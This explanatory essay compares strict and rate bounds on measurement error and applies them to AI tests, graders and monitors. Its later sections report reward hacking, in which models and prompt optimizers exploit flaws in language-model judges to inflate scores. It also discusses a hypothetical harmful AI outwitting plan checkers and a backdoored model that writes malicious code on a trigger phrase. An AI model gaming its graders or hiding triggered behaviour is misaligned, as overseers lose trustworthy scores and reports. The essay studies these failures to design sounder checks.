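# When the error of an evaluation or monitor can be strictly bounded, and when it is only rare

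## What it means to bound an instrument's error

An instrument's error is the difference between its reading and the quantity its user wants to know. A strict bound is a size that the error never exceeds while stated assumptions hold. A rate bound only limits how often the error exceeds a given size. The choice between them arises for a shop's scale and for the tests and monitors that developers apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

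An "instrument" here is anything that produces a reading of a quantity. An evaluation is an instrument for testing a system, usually before it goes into use. A monitor reads a system while it runs, and reports or stops certain events. Metrology, the science of measurement, is already this broad. *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2023), from the international committee that writes the field's standard handbooks, allows a measurement to be a computation and the thing measured to be virtual.

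### Readings, target quantities and situations

An electronic scale on a greengrocer's counter is an instrument, and so is a test suite for a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A company might use a test suite to estimate what fraction of one million logged user prompts the model answers harmfully. Testers draw 1,000 of the prompts at random, run the model on them, and have graders mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The test suite's reading is the fraction marked harmful.

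The target quantity, q, is the mass of the apples for the scale and the fraction of harmful answers in the whole log for the test suite. The reading, r, and the error, r − q, both depend on the situation, w. For the scale, w covers the load, the temperature, the slope of the counter, the state of the sensor and anything else that affects the result. For the test suite, it covers the model, the log, the 1,000 prompts the testers happened to draw, and the graders' marks.

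Nobody observes q directly, so nobody observes the error either. *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) treats both as theoretical concepts used to explain why readings vary. Random errors scatter the readings when someone repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Systematic errors shift all those readings in the same way, so repetition does not reveal them. A scale whose zero is 3 g too high has a systematic error, and so does a test suite whose graders always overlook one type of harmful answer. Drawing more prompts reduces the scatter in the suite's results but not the error from the graders.

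Bounding an error requires a definition of q, but a complete description of a quantity would take an infinite amount of information, as JCGM (2008) points out in its main guide to uncertainty. Its example is the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. The description does not specify where on the sheet to measure, and the thickness varies from place to place, so different values fit the definition. "How often the model gives harmful answers" is even less well defined, since it leaves open which prompts count, which settings the model runs under and whose standard of harm applies. The log of one million prompts settles only which prompts count.

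The admissible set, A, contains all the situations in which the stated assumptions hold. For the scale, A might contain every weighing with a load of at most 10 kg, a level counter, a temperature between −10 and 40 °C, and an unbroken seal. Manufacturers publish limits like this temperature range as rated operating conditions.

### The two bounds

A strict bound ε on A is the statement

for every w in A: |r(w) − q(w)| ≤ ε.

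A rate bound needs a probability distribution P over situations. It is the statement

P( |r(w) − q(w)| > ε ) ≤ δ.

The first statement covers every situation in A, so a single one with a larger error refutes it. The second allows such situations, even many of them, as long as their total probability under P is small. It also holds only for that P. For example, a scale might err by more than 5 g only on loads above 9 kg. If one in a thousand of a greengrocer's weighings is that heavy, ε = 5 g comes with δ = 0.001. If the greengrocer sells the scale to a potato merchant who weighs only 10 kg sacks, that δ no longer applies, even though the scale hasn't changed. A strict bound of 5 g on loads up to 9 kg would hold in both shops.

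The two bounds can be far apart, as the test suite shows. If the graders make no mistakes and the model always answers a given prompt in the same way, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random draws, limits the probability of an error above ε to 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of prompts drawn. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.013, a useful rate bound. The best strict bound is 1 − 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.999. The error reaches that bound if the model answers exactly 1,000 prompts in the log harmfully and the testers happen to draw those 1,000, because the reading is then 1 and the target quantity is 0.001.

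Here the rate bound holds for every model and every log of that size because the testers draw the prompts at random themselves, so they don't need to assume anything about which models are common. A shopkeeper doesn't control what is put on the scale and has to infer δ from a record of past weighings. That inference can also be wrong, and the chance that a statistical procedure gives a false rate bound is its confidence shortfall, α, which is separate from δ.

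### Why probability zero is not impossibility

For a single distribution, a strict bound is stronger than a rate bound with δ = 0, because an outcome with probability zero can still occur. Suppose we draw a point uniformly at random from a line of length 1. Any particular point lies inside an interval of length 1/10, so the probability of drawing it is at most 1/10. The same point also lies inside arbitrarily short intervals, so the probability of drawing it must be zero. Yet the draw always produces some point, and that point had probability zero beforehand.

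Some philosophers want to reserve probability zero for impossible events, a requirement called regularity. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that this requirement conflicts with symmetry, even if infinitely small probabilities are allowed. Its example is a dartboard with a spoke drawn from the centre to the rim, a second spoke one radian further round, and so on for ever. No two spokes coincide, because a whole number of radians never makes up a whole number of turns. Rotating the entire collection by one radian moves each spoke onto the next, which leaves the same collection without its first spoke. Under regularity the missing spoke has a positive probability, so the dart is more likely to hit the original collection than the rotated one, even if the board is symmetrical and the throw is unaimed. Most people would rather keep the symmetry and accept that events of probability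 zero can happen.

Suppose a flaw in a scale's software makes it misread only one exact load. If loads vary continuously, the probability that an ordinary customer brings that load is zero, so δ = 0 holds for ordinary customers. But a customer who knows of the flaw and can prepare the load exactly can make the scale misread every time.

When there are only finitely many situations and each has a positive probability, an event has probability zero exactly when it is impossible. A possible event can still be extremely improbable. If testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from a million, their chance of getting one particular set is less than 1 in 10^3400, so they can reasonably ignore the risk of drawing a particular bad set. That probability doesn't apply if the model's developer chooses the prompts.

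### The exact relation between the two

A strict bound ε on A is equivalent to a rate bound with the same ε and δ = 0 for *every* distribution on A. To prove this, let B be the set of situations in A where the error exceeds ε.

If the bound is strict, B is empty, so every distribution on A gives it probability zero. Conversely, if the bound is not strict, B contains at least one situation, w₀. Consider the distribution on A that puts all its weight on w₀. Under it, the probability of an error above ε is 1, so δ = 0 fails for that distribution.

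The argument also shows that if any δ below 1 held for every distribution on A, B would have to be empty, because the concentrated distribution gives B probability 1. A promise of "at most one per cent, whatever the circumstances" is therefore either a strict bound or a promise that leaves out some restriction on the circumstances. For the test suite, the restriction is that the draw is random and independent of everything else, but the model and the log can be arbitrary.

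An adversary here is someone who chooses the distribution. If the adversary can bring about any situation in A, only a strict bound is useful.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

A strict bound on A leaves situations outside A untouched. Let P now be a distribution over all situations, inside A and out. If the bound is strict on A, every situation with an error above ε lies outside A, and a set is never more probable than a larger set that contains it. Hence

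P(error > ε) ≤ P(A fails).

A strict bound rules out larger errors only when the instrument's assumed conditions hold, so the unconditional claim is only as strong as the case for those conditions. If one weighing in 500 takes place on a tilted counter or with a broken seal, the scale's strict bound of 5 g guarantees only that larger errors occur in at most 0.2 per cent of weighings. The true figure may be lower, since a scale outside its conditions can still read correctly.

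If the bound that applies when A holds is a rate bound instead of a strict one, the right-hand side becomes at most δ + P(A fails). Lowering δ from one in a million to zero would then improve the scale's total only from 0.2001 to 0.2 per cent. A strict bound is useful mainly because it replaces a question about errors, which nobody can see, with a question about assumptions, some of which people can check. For example, an inspector can look at a seal and put a spirit level on a counter. For assumptions that can't be checked, someone has to estimate the probability that A fails.

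If A is defined as the set of situations in which the error is small, a strict bound holds by definition, but it tells us nothing new because P(A fails) is then the probability of a large error. A is informative only when people can tell whether it holds without already knowing q. The opposite problem is an A that leaves out something relevant. JCGM warns in its 2008 guide that a systematic effect may go unrecognised, and then even a small evaluated uncertainty is "no guarantee" of a small error.

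### Grounds for calling an error impossible

People call an error impossible on three quite different grounds, and each adds its own assumptions to A.

Mathematics is the strongest basis for a bound. A display that rounds to the nearest 2 g cannot add more than 1 g of rounding error, and the figure of 0.999 for the test suite follows from counting alone. Such a bound can still fail if the mathematics doesn't match the object, for instance if the software rounds down when its designer believed it rounded to the nearest value.

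The way an instrument is built can also rule out an error. Too much weight can bend a scale's sensor permanently and make every later reading wrong. A steel stop under the pan prevents this by taking the excess load before the sensor bends that far. Likewise, a model running on a computer with no network connection of any kind cannot look up a test's answers online. These claims depend on physical law and on the parts being present and intact.

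A rule that forbids an error does not make the error impossible. In metrology, JCGM defines the maximum permissible error as an extreme value of error "permitted by specifications or regulations", but a scale can exceed that limit and still be in use. Likewise, developers can break a rule against training a model on a test's questions. A derivation can include the assumption that everyone complied with such a rule, but P(A fails) then includes the probability that someone did not.

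### Instruments that answer yes or no

Many instruments return a yes-or-no verdict instead of a number. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the size of the error is 0 when the instrument is right and 1 when it is wrong, so a strict bound with any ε below 1 means that the instrument is never wrong on A.

Often only one of a checker's two possible mistakes, a wrong yes or a wrong no, can be ruled out. Such a checker has one-sided error. A checker is sound if the property holds whenever it returns yes, and complete if it returns yes whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that always returns no is sound and one that always returns yes is complete. It is harder to guarantee one while keeping enough of the other for the checker to be useful.

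A measurement with a strictly bounded error can be used to build a sound check. Suppose a packer wants to know whether a bag holds at least 500 g, and the scale's error never exceeds 5 g. If the packer accepts only readings of 505 g or more, each accepted bag holds at least 505 − 5 = 500 g, so the check is sound. It is incomplete, because a 503 g bag may read 499 g and be rejected. Accepting readings of 495 g or more would make the check complete but unsound. If bags can have any mass near 500 g, no threshold makes the check both sound and complete unless the error is zero.

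The opposite holds when the testers use the test suite to check whether the model is free of harmful answers on the entire log. They return no as soon as they find one harmful answer, and yes if all 1,000 answers are harmless. If the grading is correct, every no is right, which makes the procedure complete. But a yes may well be wrong. If 100 of the million answers are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them about 90 per cent of the time.

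### Metrology's move from error to uncertainty

The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) describes an older Error Approach, in which metrologists usually estimated only an upper limit on the total error and had no rule for combining its random and systematic parts. A 1980 recommendation proposed expressing every component as a variance, and the guide that followed in 1993 made this the international practice. Metrologists following it assign a probability distribution even to an unknown fixed offset, to express a degree of belief about its value.

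JCGM's 2008 guide argues against the older "safe" figures partly on practical grounds. Someone who uses another laboratory's result needs a realistic uncertainty to feed into further calculations, and a largest conceivable error does not fit the formula. Exaggerated figures also waste money, since they lead people to buy better instruments than they need or to throw away good products. The drawback of the change is that a plus-or-minus figure often does not bound the error. *Measurement Uncertainty*, a guide from NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of a physical constant reported with its standard uncertainty. If the distribution is normal, the probability that the true value lies within that range is 68 per cent, which leaves nearly one chance in three that it lies outside.

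Scientists in many fields still follow the older view and treat uncertainty as the possible size of an error, according to Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty*. De Courtenay and Grégis argue that error should stay central to measurement. The metrologists in JCGM's two working groups could not agree on a proposal to redefine measurement uncertainty as the "doubt" that remains after measuring, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), and the draft of the next vocabulary kept the older definition. That draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to a vote in April 2026 and still included an entry for maximum permissible error.

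## Deciding whether the use needs a strict bound

Whether a rate bound is good enough depends mostly on how people use the readings. A greengrocer who uses each weighing separately loses little from a rare error. The same error matters more to someone who compares many readings and acts on the highest, because an error that raises a reading also makes it more likely to be the highest. Companies select this way when they keep the best-scoring of several AI models or train a model to score well.

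### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a company scores a pool of candidates, such as versions of a model, and keeps the one with the highest score. If every score is within ε of the candidate's true value, the company's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate in the pool. To prove this, let s be the candidate the company selects and b the one with the highest true value. Then

q(s) ≥ r(s) − ε, since no score is more than ε too high;

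r(s) ≥ r(b), since s has the highest score;

r(b) ≥ q(b) − ε, since no score is more than ε too low.

Together these give q(s) ≥ q(b) − 2ε.

For example, if scores run from 0 to 100 and ε = 2, the best candidate might have a true value of 90 but score only 88. A candidate with a true value of 86.1 could then score 88.1 and win, leaving the company with 3.9 points less than the best candidate would have given it. A candidate with a true value below 86 cannot win, because its score stays below 88.

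The proof doesn't depend on how many candidates there are or where they come from. The company can lose at most 4 points whether it searches ten candidates or ten billion, even if a supplier designs them to exploit every flaw in the test. But the guarantee is only useful if ε is small. The test suite that samples 1,000 prompts from a million has a strict bound of 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its 2ε limit of 1.998 is larger than any possible loss.

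### When wrong scores are only rare

Now suppose that each candidate independently has a probability δ = 0.0001 of getting a wrong score, and that all other scores are exact. The probability that a pool of N candidates contains at least one wrong score is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. This is about 1 per cent for 100 candidates, 63 per cent for 10,000 and nearly 100 per cent for 100,000.

Scores that are wrongly low rarely affect the choice. But if the wrong scores are higher than any correct score, the company picks a wrongly scored candidate whenever the pool contains one. A test that errs this way once in 10,000 candidates gives the wrong winner in almost every search through 100,000.

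Searching until an answer passes has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability c, and a grader accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability δ. Among the accepted answers, the share of wrong ones is

(1 − c)δ / (c + (1 − c)δ).

With δ = 0.02, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 2 per cent on problems that the model gets right half the time, but 66 per cent on problems that it gets right one time in a hundred, even though the grader is equally accurate on both. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested this on mathematics problems grouped by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic grader accepted an answer. Human experts judged 28 per cent of the accepted answers wrong where the model needed two attempts, 35 per cent where it needed three or four, and 49 per cent where it needed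 five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the last group judged only 24.4 and 12.6 per cent wrong, so a second automatic grader might not have revealed the problem.

### Limiting the selection

Someone who has only a rate bound can limit how strongly the scores affect the choice. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a human would likely take. It ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction f.

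This makes each option at most 1/f times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If the wrongly scored options originally had a total probability of δ, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most δ/f. With δ = 0.0001, picking from the top hundredth gives a risk of at most 1 per cent. The same reasoning bounds expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that picking from the top tenth has at most ten times the expected cost of following the original distribution.

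The rule also applies to picking the best of N random draws, because this makes no option more than N times as likely. The risk is then at most Nδ, which is 1 per cent for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws, Nδ reaches 1, so the rule no longer gives a useful bound.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, which the δ/f rule leaves open. The bound also weakens with repetition, since ten decisions in a row, each drawn from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times more likely than it was under the trusted distribution.

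Whether quantilization is the best choice depends on how far an option's true value can differ from its score. The online essay *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee when options can be much worse than they look but not much better. This is because an adversary can put all the hidden harm on whichever option a strategy favours most. If hidden losses have a known limit, the essay points out, taking the highest score may work better. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the original distribution gives any guarantee.

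Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that restricting optimization in this general way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. A strict bound avoids that loss because it lets people search as hard as they like.

### Errors of varying size

Many scores are never exactly right, and for those, the frequency of very large errors matters most. Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a score as the true value plus an error, r = q + e, and analyzes what happens to q when someone keeps only options with r above a threshold t. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

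The answer depends on how fast the probability falls as values become more extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed. If the true value q and the error e are both normal, a very high score usually comes from a fairly high q together with a fairly large e, because an extreme value of either one alone is too improbable. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error.

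*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved both halves of this. Suppose q and e are independent and q has a finite mean. If e is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than q's, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the average over all options as t rises, so very strong selection is no better than picking at random. But if the tail of e falls faster than any exponential and q has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as t rises.

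They also studied the common practice of penalising a language model for drifting from its original behaviour while training it on the scores of a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when both versions produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some altered model has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, because it only has to produce outputs with enormous scores slightly more often. If the true values are light-tailed, this altered model is hardly better than the original. The result does not require independence.

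The reassuring results for light-tailed errors require the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value, q, follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact when q lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 when q lies inside it. Very high scores then nearly always come from large errors on middling options. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling options need a smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving the expected true value.

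*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. When the true value q and the error e are jointly normal and q varies more than e, selecting harder on the score keeps raising the expected true value, even though the correlation between score and true value among the selected options falls to zero. In the heavy-tailed case, large errors accompany low true values, and selection drives the true value down to its minimum.

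A review published with Thomas and Kwa's essay argues that it is implausible for errors to be independent of the true values in the uses people worry about. A human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but misjudge one written to manipulate the reader. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the errors depend on the true values, which would explain why earlier experimenters saw quality fall under strong optimization. These questions don't affect the 2ε result, which holds however the errors and the true values are related.

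A grader that is accurate on average can still have this problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues analysed best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. They assumed only that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the language model's typical answers, and proved that the quality of the chosen answer can fall beyond some N. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. Their own method, which limits how far the choice departs from the language model's usual answers, did not get worse as N grew.

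Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replied that it is more natural to judge a reward model by how often it ranks two typical answers correctly. On that measure, best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is optimal. But they agree that a large N favors answers the reward model scores too highly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how large is too large. They assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions. If right answers have the higher mean score but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

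N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1, N* is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25, but only about 7 when they differ by 0.5. A grader can therefore look reliable in a small trial and fail in a larger search.

### Experiments on training against imperfect graders

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and shifts towards the ones that score well, so training is also a form of selection. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and its verdicts were the only reward. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected.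 This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science.

With a more accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Even so, judges who rated the answers freely preferred the original model to the trained one, although judges who used the criteria preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers had become less factually correct and less concise. A strict bound on the grader's error would not have solved this, because the criteria left out things that matter in a good answer.

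Selection can exploit a grader even when the model's parameters don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes automated loops in which an optimizer rewrites an AI system's instructions and a language model judges the results. In one case, the optimizer wrapped every explanation in stock phrases full of words the judge favoured. The judged pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, although the new wording added nothing. Across six test suites, every run that exploited the measurement reported 100 per cent, compared with 35.3 to 88.9 per cent for clean runs.

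*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies which flaws a model exploits first. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model as its only judge. Some judges accept junk such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each type of junk, the researchers calculated the expected number of rewarded junk answers per training step, which they call exposure. It is the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share consisting of that junk and the judge's rate of accepting it.

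The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the flaw that had the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. The model exploited no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. One judge accepted each type of junk on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and the model never exploited that judge.

This is some evidence for relying on a low error rate in a short training run. If junk made up 4 per cent of the answers and that judge accepted 0.4 per cent of it, a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each would reward only about 12 junk answers. In the main runs, exploitation began after 234 to 804 had been rewarded. But a longer run, or a model more inclined to produce junk, could reach those numbers with the same judge. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model to produce the junk, because the original model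 did so in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The judge's error rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will exploit it.

### Repetition and irreversible harm

Rare errors also accumulate without any selection. A monitor that reads a million events a day with δ = 0.0001 makes up to 100 errors a day on average. With δ = 0.000001, the average is at most one a day, or 365 a year. Over n uses, the expected number of errors and the probability of at least one error are both at most nδ, even if the errors are not independent. For this bound to keep the monitor's chance of any error in a year below 1 per cent, δ would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion, and ordinary sampling cannot establish such a low rate.

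Under a strict bound, all these uses can rest on a single assumption. Suppose a monitor never errs while its software is intact, and the chance that someone alters the software during the year is one in 1,000. The chance of any error that year is then at most one in 1,000, whether the monitor reads a million events or a billion. If the assumption can fail separately for each event, the chance of an error grows with the number of events.

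Whether an accumulated error rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A monitor might stop an AI system from deleting files that people still need. If the files have backups, one miss a day may take an hour of work to fix, and the company can weigh that against the price of a better monitor. If the files are the only copies, a single miss can destroy something permanently, even if the average error rate is low. Making backups may be easier than improving the monitor, and it removes the need for a strict bound.

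### Reasons for assuming the worst

People sometimes defend a strict bound by saying one should plan for the worst case. The 2021 essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for doing so, but only some of them are relevant to deciding whether a use needs a strict bound.

One reason to need a strict bound is that somebody is searching for the instrument's errors. The essay imagines ten clever people checking the plans of an AI system that wants to cause harm. The system will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if only a tiny share of possible plans are harmful. AI systems have exploited faults even in a proof checker. The essay contrasts this with training, which might produce a dangerous model by accident but does not search for one, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce.

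Cryptographers have a different reason. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message so that their methods also work in easier conditions, but they aren't predicting that someone is listening. Others concentrate on bad scenarios because they think their work will make the most difference there. Neither reason shows that a particular scale or monitor needs a strict bound.

### When a rate bound is enough

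A rate bound is usually the better choice if nobody selects on the readings, the uses are few and the losses are limited. Suppose a greengrocer makes 60,000 weighings a year, each with at most a δ = 0.001 chance of an error above 5 g. He can expect at most 60 such errors a year. If none costs him more than 50 pence, his average loss is at most £30 a year. A scale with a strict bound is worth buying only if its extra price and upkeep come to less than that.

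A rate bound can also be enough for some kinds of selection. If δ = 0.0001 for each candidate, a company that picks the best of 100 independently drawn candidates runs a risk of at most 1 per cent. It can reasonably accept that risk if it can replace a bad choice later. It should not use the same δ for a larger pool, or for candidates trained on the test.

In the table, n is the number of separate uses and N is the number of candidates.

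| Use of the readings | Risk if only δ is known | Suitable bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uses with limited, repairable losses | At most nδ errors on average | Rate bound, if nδ times the loss per error is affordable |
| Separate uses where one error does irreversible harm | At most nδ chance of the harm | Strict bound, unless nδ is negligible |
| Picking the best of N random candidates | At most Nδ chance of a wrongly scored choice | Rate bound if Nδ is small, otherwise strict bound |
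| Picking at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution | At most δ/f chance of a wrongly scored choice | Rate bound if δ/f is small, otherwise strict bound |
| Training a model on the scores | Unknown, because training changes what the instrument reads | Strict bound |
| Readings of things an adversary chooses | Up to 1 | Strict bound |

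## Checking whether a strict bound can exist

A strict bound small enough to be useful may not exist, so it is worth checking before trying to derive one. An instrument often gives the same reading in many different situations. If the target quantity varies widely among them, no estimate based only on the reading can be accurate in all of them.

### The half-width test

The test starts by collecting all the true values that the assumptions allow for a given reading. For a reading of x, this set is

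C(x) = { q(w) : w is in A and r(w) = x }.

Suppose the values in C(x) run from a to b. Any single estimate is at least (b − a)/2 away from one of these ends, because its distances from them add up to at least b − a. The midpoint is at most (b − a)/2 away from every value in the set, so it achieves the smallest worst-case error that any interpretation can, which is half the width of the set. The best strict bound for the whole instrument is the largest of these half-widths across its possible readings.

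For example, suppose a scale rounds to the nearest gram and has an unknown offset of up to 2 g in either direction. If it shows 100 g, the load plus the offset lies between 99.5 and 100.5 g, so the load lies between 97.5 and 102.5 g. An estimate of 100 g is therefore off by at most 2.5 g, and no other estimate from this one reading can guarantee a smaller error.

The midpoint can differ from the number on the display. If the same scale reads 0 to 2 g too high, a reading of 100 g means the load is between 97.5 and 100.5 g. An estimate of 100 g could then be wrong by as much as 2.5 g, but the midpoint, 99 g, is wrong by at most 1.5 g.

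Weighing the empty pan shrinks the set of possible loads, but weighing the same load again doesn't, because this scale shows 100 g again. If the empty pan reads 1 g, the offset is between 0.5 and 1.5 g, which leaves loads from 98 to 100 g and a bound of 1 g. This adds the assumption that the offset stays the same between the two weighings. If the empty pan reads 4 g, no offset of up to 2 g fits, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

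The radius of information is the worst-case error of the best algorithm that uses only the data and the prior knowledge (Krieg, 2019, *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems*). For a quantity with several components, such as a position on a map, it is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the compatible values. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026) notes that this radius lies between half the largest distance between compatible values and all of it. If the compatible positions are the corners of a triangle with sides of 1 m, the radius is about 0.58 m. The best estimate is the centre of the ball, but this can be hard to find when the set of compatible values is complicated, so people often use a good but suboptimal estimate.

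The same check applies to the test suite that samples 1,000 prompts from a log of a million. Whatever the sample shows, the other 999,000 answers could all be harmless or all be harmful. The possible values for the share of harmful answers in the log therefore span 0.999, and the best strict bound is 0.4995, which comes from estimating the midpoint. This is half the bound for using the sample's share as the estimate, but the midpoint is a poor estimate in practice because, even after 1,000 harmless answers, it would put the share of harmful answers in the log at about one half. When the half-width is this large, only a rate bound is useful unless someone can add information or assumptions.

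### Yes-or-no quantities

If the target quantity is a yes or a no, such as whether a situation is safe, the set C(x) contains one value or both. The verdict can always be right only if no safe situation gives the same reading as an unsafe one, because any verdict on a shared reading is wrong for one of the two situations.

A sound check never passes an unsafe situation, but it may reject safe ones. It can return yes on every reading that only safe situations produce, and no on all others. Suppose a packer uses the scale with the 2 g offset to check that bags hold at least 500 g. A reading of 503 g or more occurs only with bags of at least 500.5 g, and a reading of 497 g or less occurs only with bags of at most 499.5 g. Full and underfilled bags can both produce readings from 498 to 502 g. A packer who accepts only readings of 503 g or more never passes an underfilled bag, but rejects some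 full ones. If safe and unsafe situations could both produce every possible reading, the only sound check would be one that always returns no.

### Noisy instruments

A noisy instrument can give different readings of the same object. The half-width test still works if the situation w includes the noise, because C(x) then contains every value that could have produced x under some possible noise. The test does not depend on how probable each kind of noise is.

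Claude Shannon studied this problem for communication channels. Channels are the easier case because a sender can choose signals that are easy to tell apart, while someone measuring an object has to take it as it is. The ordinary capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while the probability of error approaches zero. In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, Shannon defined a second capacity, the highest rate at which the probability of error is exactly zero.

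Consider a channel that carries bits and flips each one independently with probability p = 0.001. Its ordinary capacity is

1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.989 bits per use.

A channel that flips each bit independently with probability 0.001 has a zero-error capacity of 0, because a received 1 could have been sent as a 0, and a received 0 as a 1. Sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error probability to about 3 in a million. Sending it five times reduces it to about 1 in 100 million, but errors remain possible because the noise can still flip all five copies.

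Shannon proved that every code has some chance of error if every pair of signals has some output in common. Any two messages of n signals can then produce the same output sequence, because their signals at each position share an output. Each message produces that sequence with probability at least p_min^n, where p_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which any signal produces any output. The receiver decodes the sequence as a single message, so it is wrong for at least one of the two. For M equally likely messages, the error probability is therefore at least p_min^n · (M − 1)/M, which shrinks quickly as n grows but stays above zero.

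The zero-error capacity depends on which confusions are possible, not on how likely they are. Reducing the flip rate from one in a thousand to one in a trillion greatly improves a rate bound, but the zero-error capacity remains 0. Similarly, if a language model that grades answers samples its words at random, and has some chance of accepting a wrong answer and some chance of rejecting a right one, a vote among any number of independent gradings can still go wrong.

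If some pairs of signals share no output, perfect communication is possible, sometimes at a higher rate than one would expect. Shannon's example has five signals, 0 to 4, arranged in a ring, and the receiver can confuse each signal only with its two neighbours. In one use, the sender can choose between at most two signals that are never confused, such as 0 and 2. Two uses then give four messages: 00, 02, 20 and 22. But the sender can do better with

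00, 12, 24, 31, 43.

Any two of these five have non-neighbouring signals in at least one position. For example, 00 and 12 might look the same in the first position, because 0 and 1 are neighbours, but not in the second, because 0 and 2 aren't. László Lovász proved in 1979 that longer codes cannot beat this rate of √5, or about 2.24, distinguishable signals per use. Repeating each signal would not have helped, since 00 and 11 can always produce the same output. The gain comes from combining different signals, just as weighing an empty pan helps where weighing the same load again does not.

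### Models that agree on every tested input

Suppose one language model answers every possible prompt harmlessly. A second gives the same answers, except that it writes malicious code when a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase, the two models get the same test results. So if even one possible prompt is untested, nobody can guarantee from the results alone that a model is harmless on all prompts, unless the assumptions rule out models like the second.

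In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats behavioural tests as measuring instruments and reaches the same conclusion in general form. A finite test can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the testers observe. Otherwise, a good result shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave alike under the test, some of which may behave very differently elsewhere.

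This rules out a strict bound but leaves open how large the error is on average. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates lower limits on the average error for testers who see only a model's outputs. In this set-up, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up a share s of the inputs in testing and a larger share, at least u, in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on data containing very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. The testers want to estimate the model's average loss in use, where loss ranges from 0 to 1. The average loss on triggers differs from the average loss on other inputs by L.

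If the testers draw m inputs at random from the test distribution, their expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(uL/4)·(1 − s)^m.

The factor (1 − s)^m is the probability that none of the m inputs is a trigger. When that happens, the testers see the same thing from both models, although the true losses differ by at least uL. The half-width argument then implies an average error of at least uL/2, so the limit would still hold with a 2 in place of the 4.

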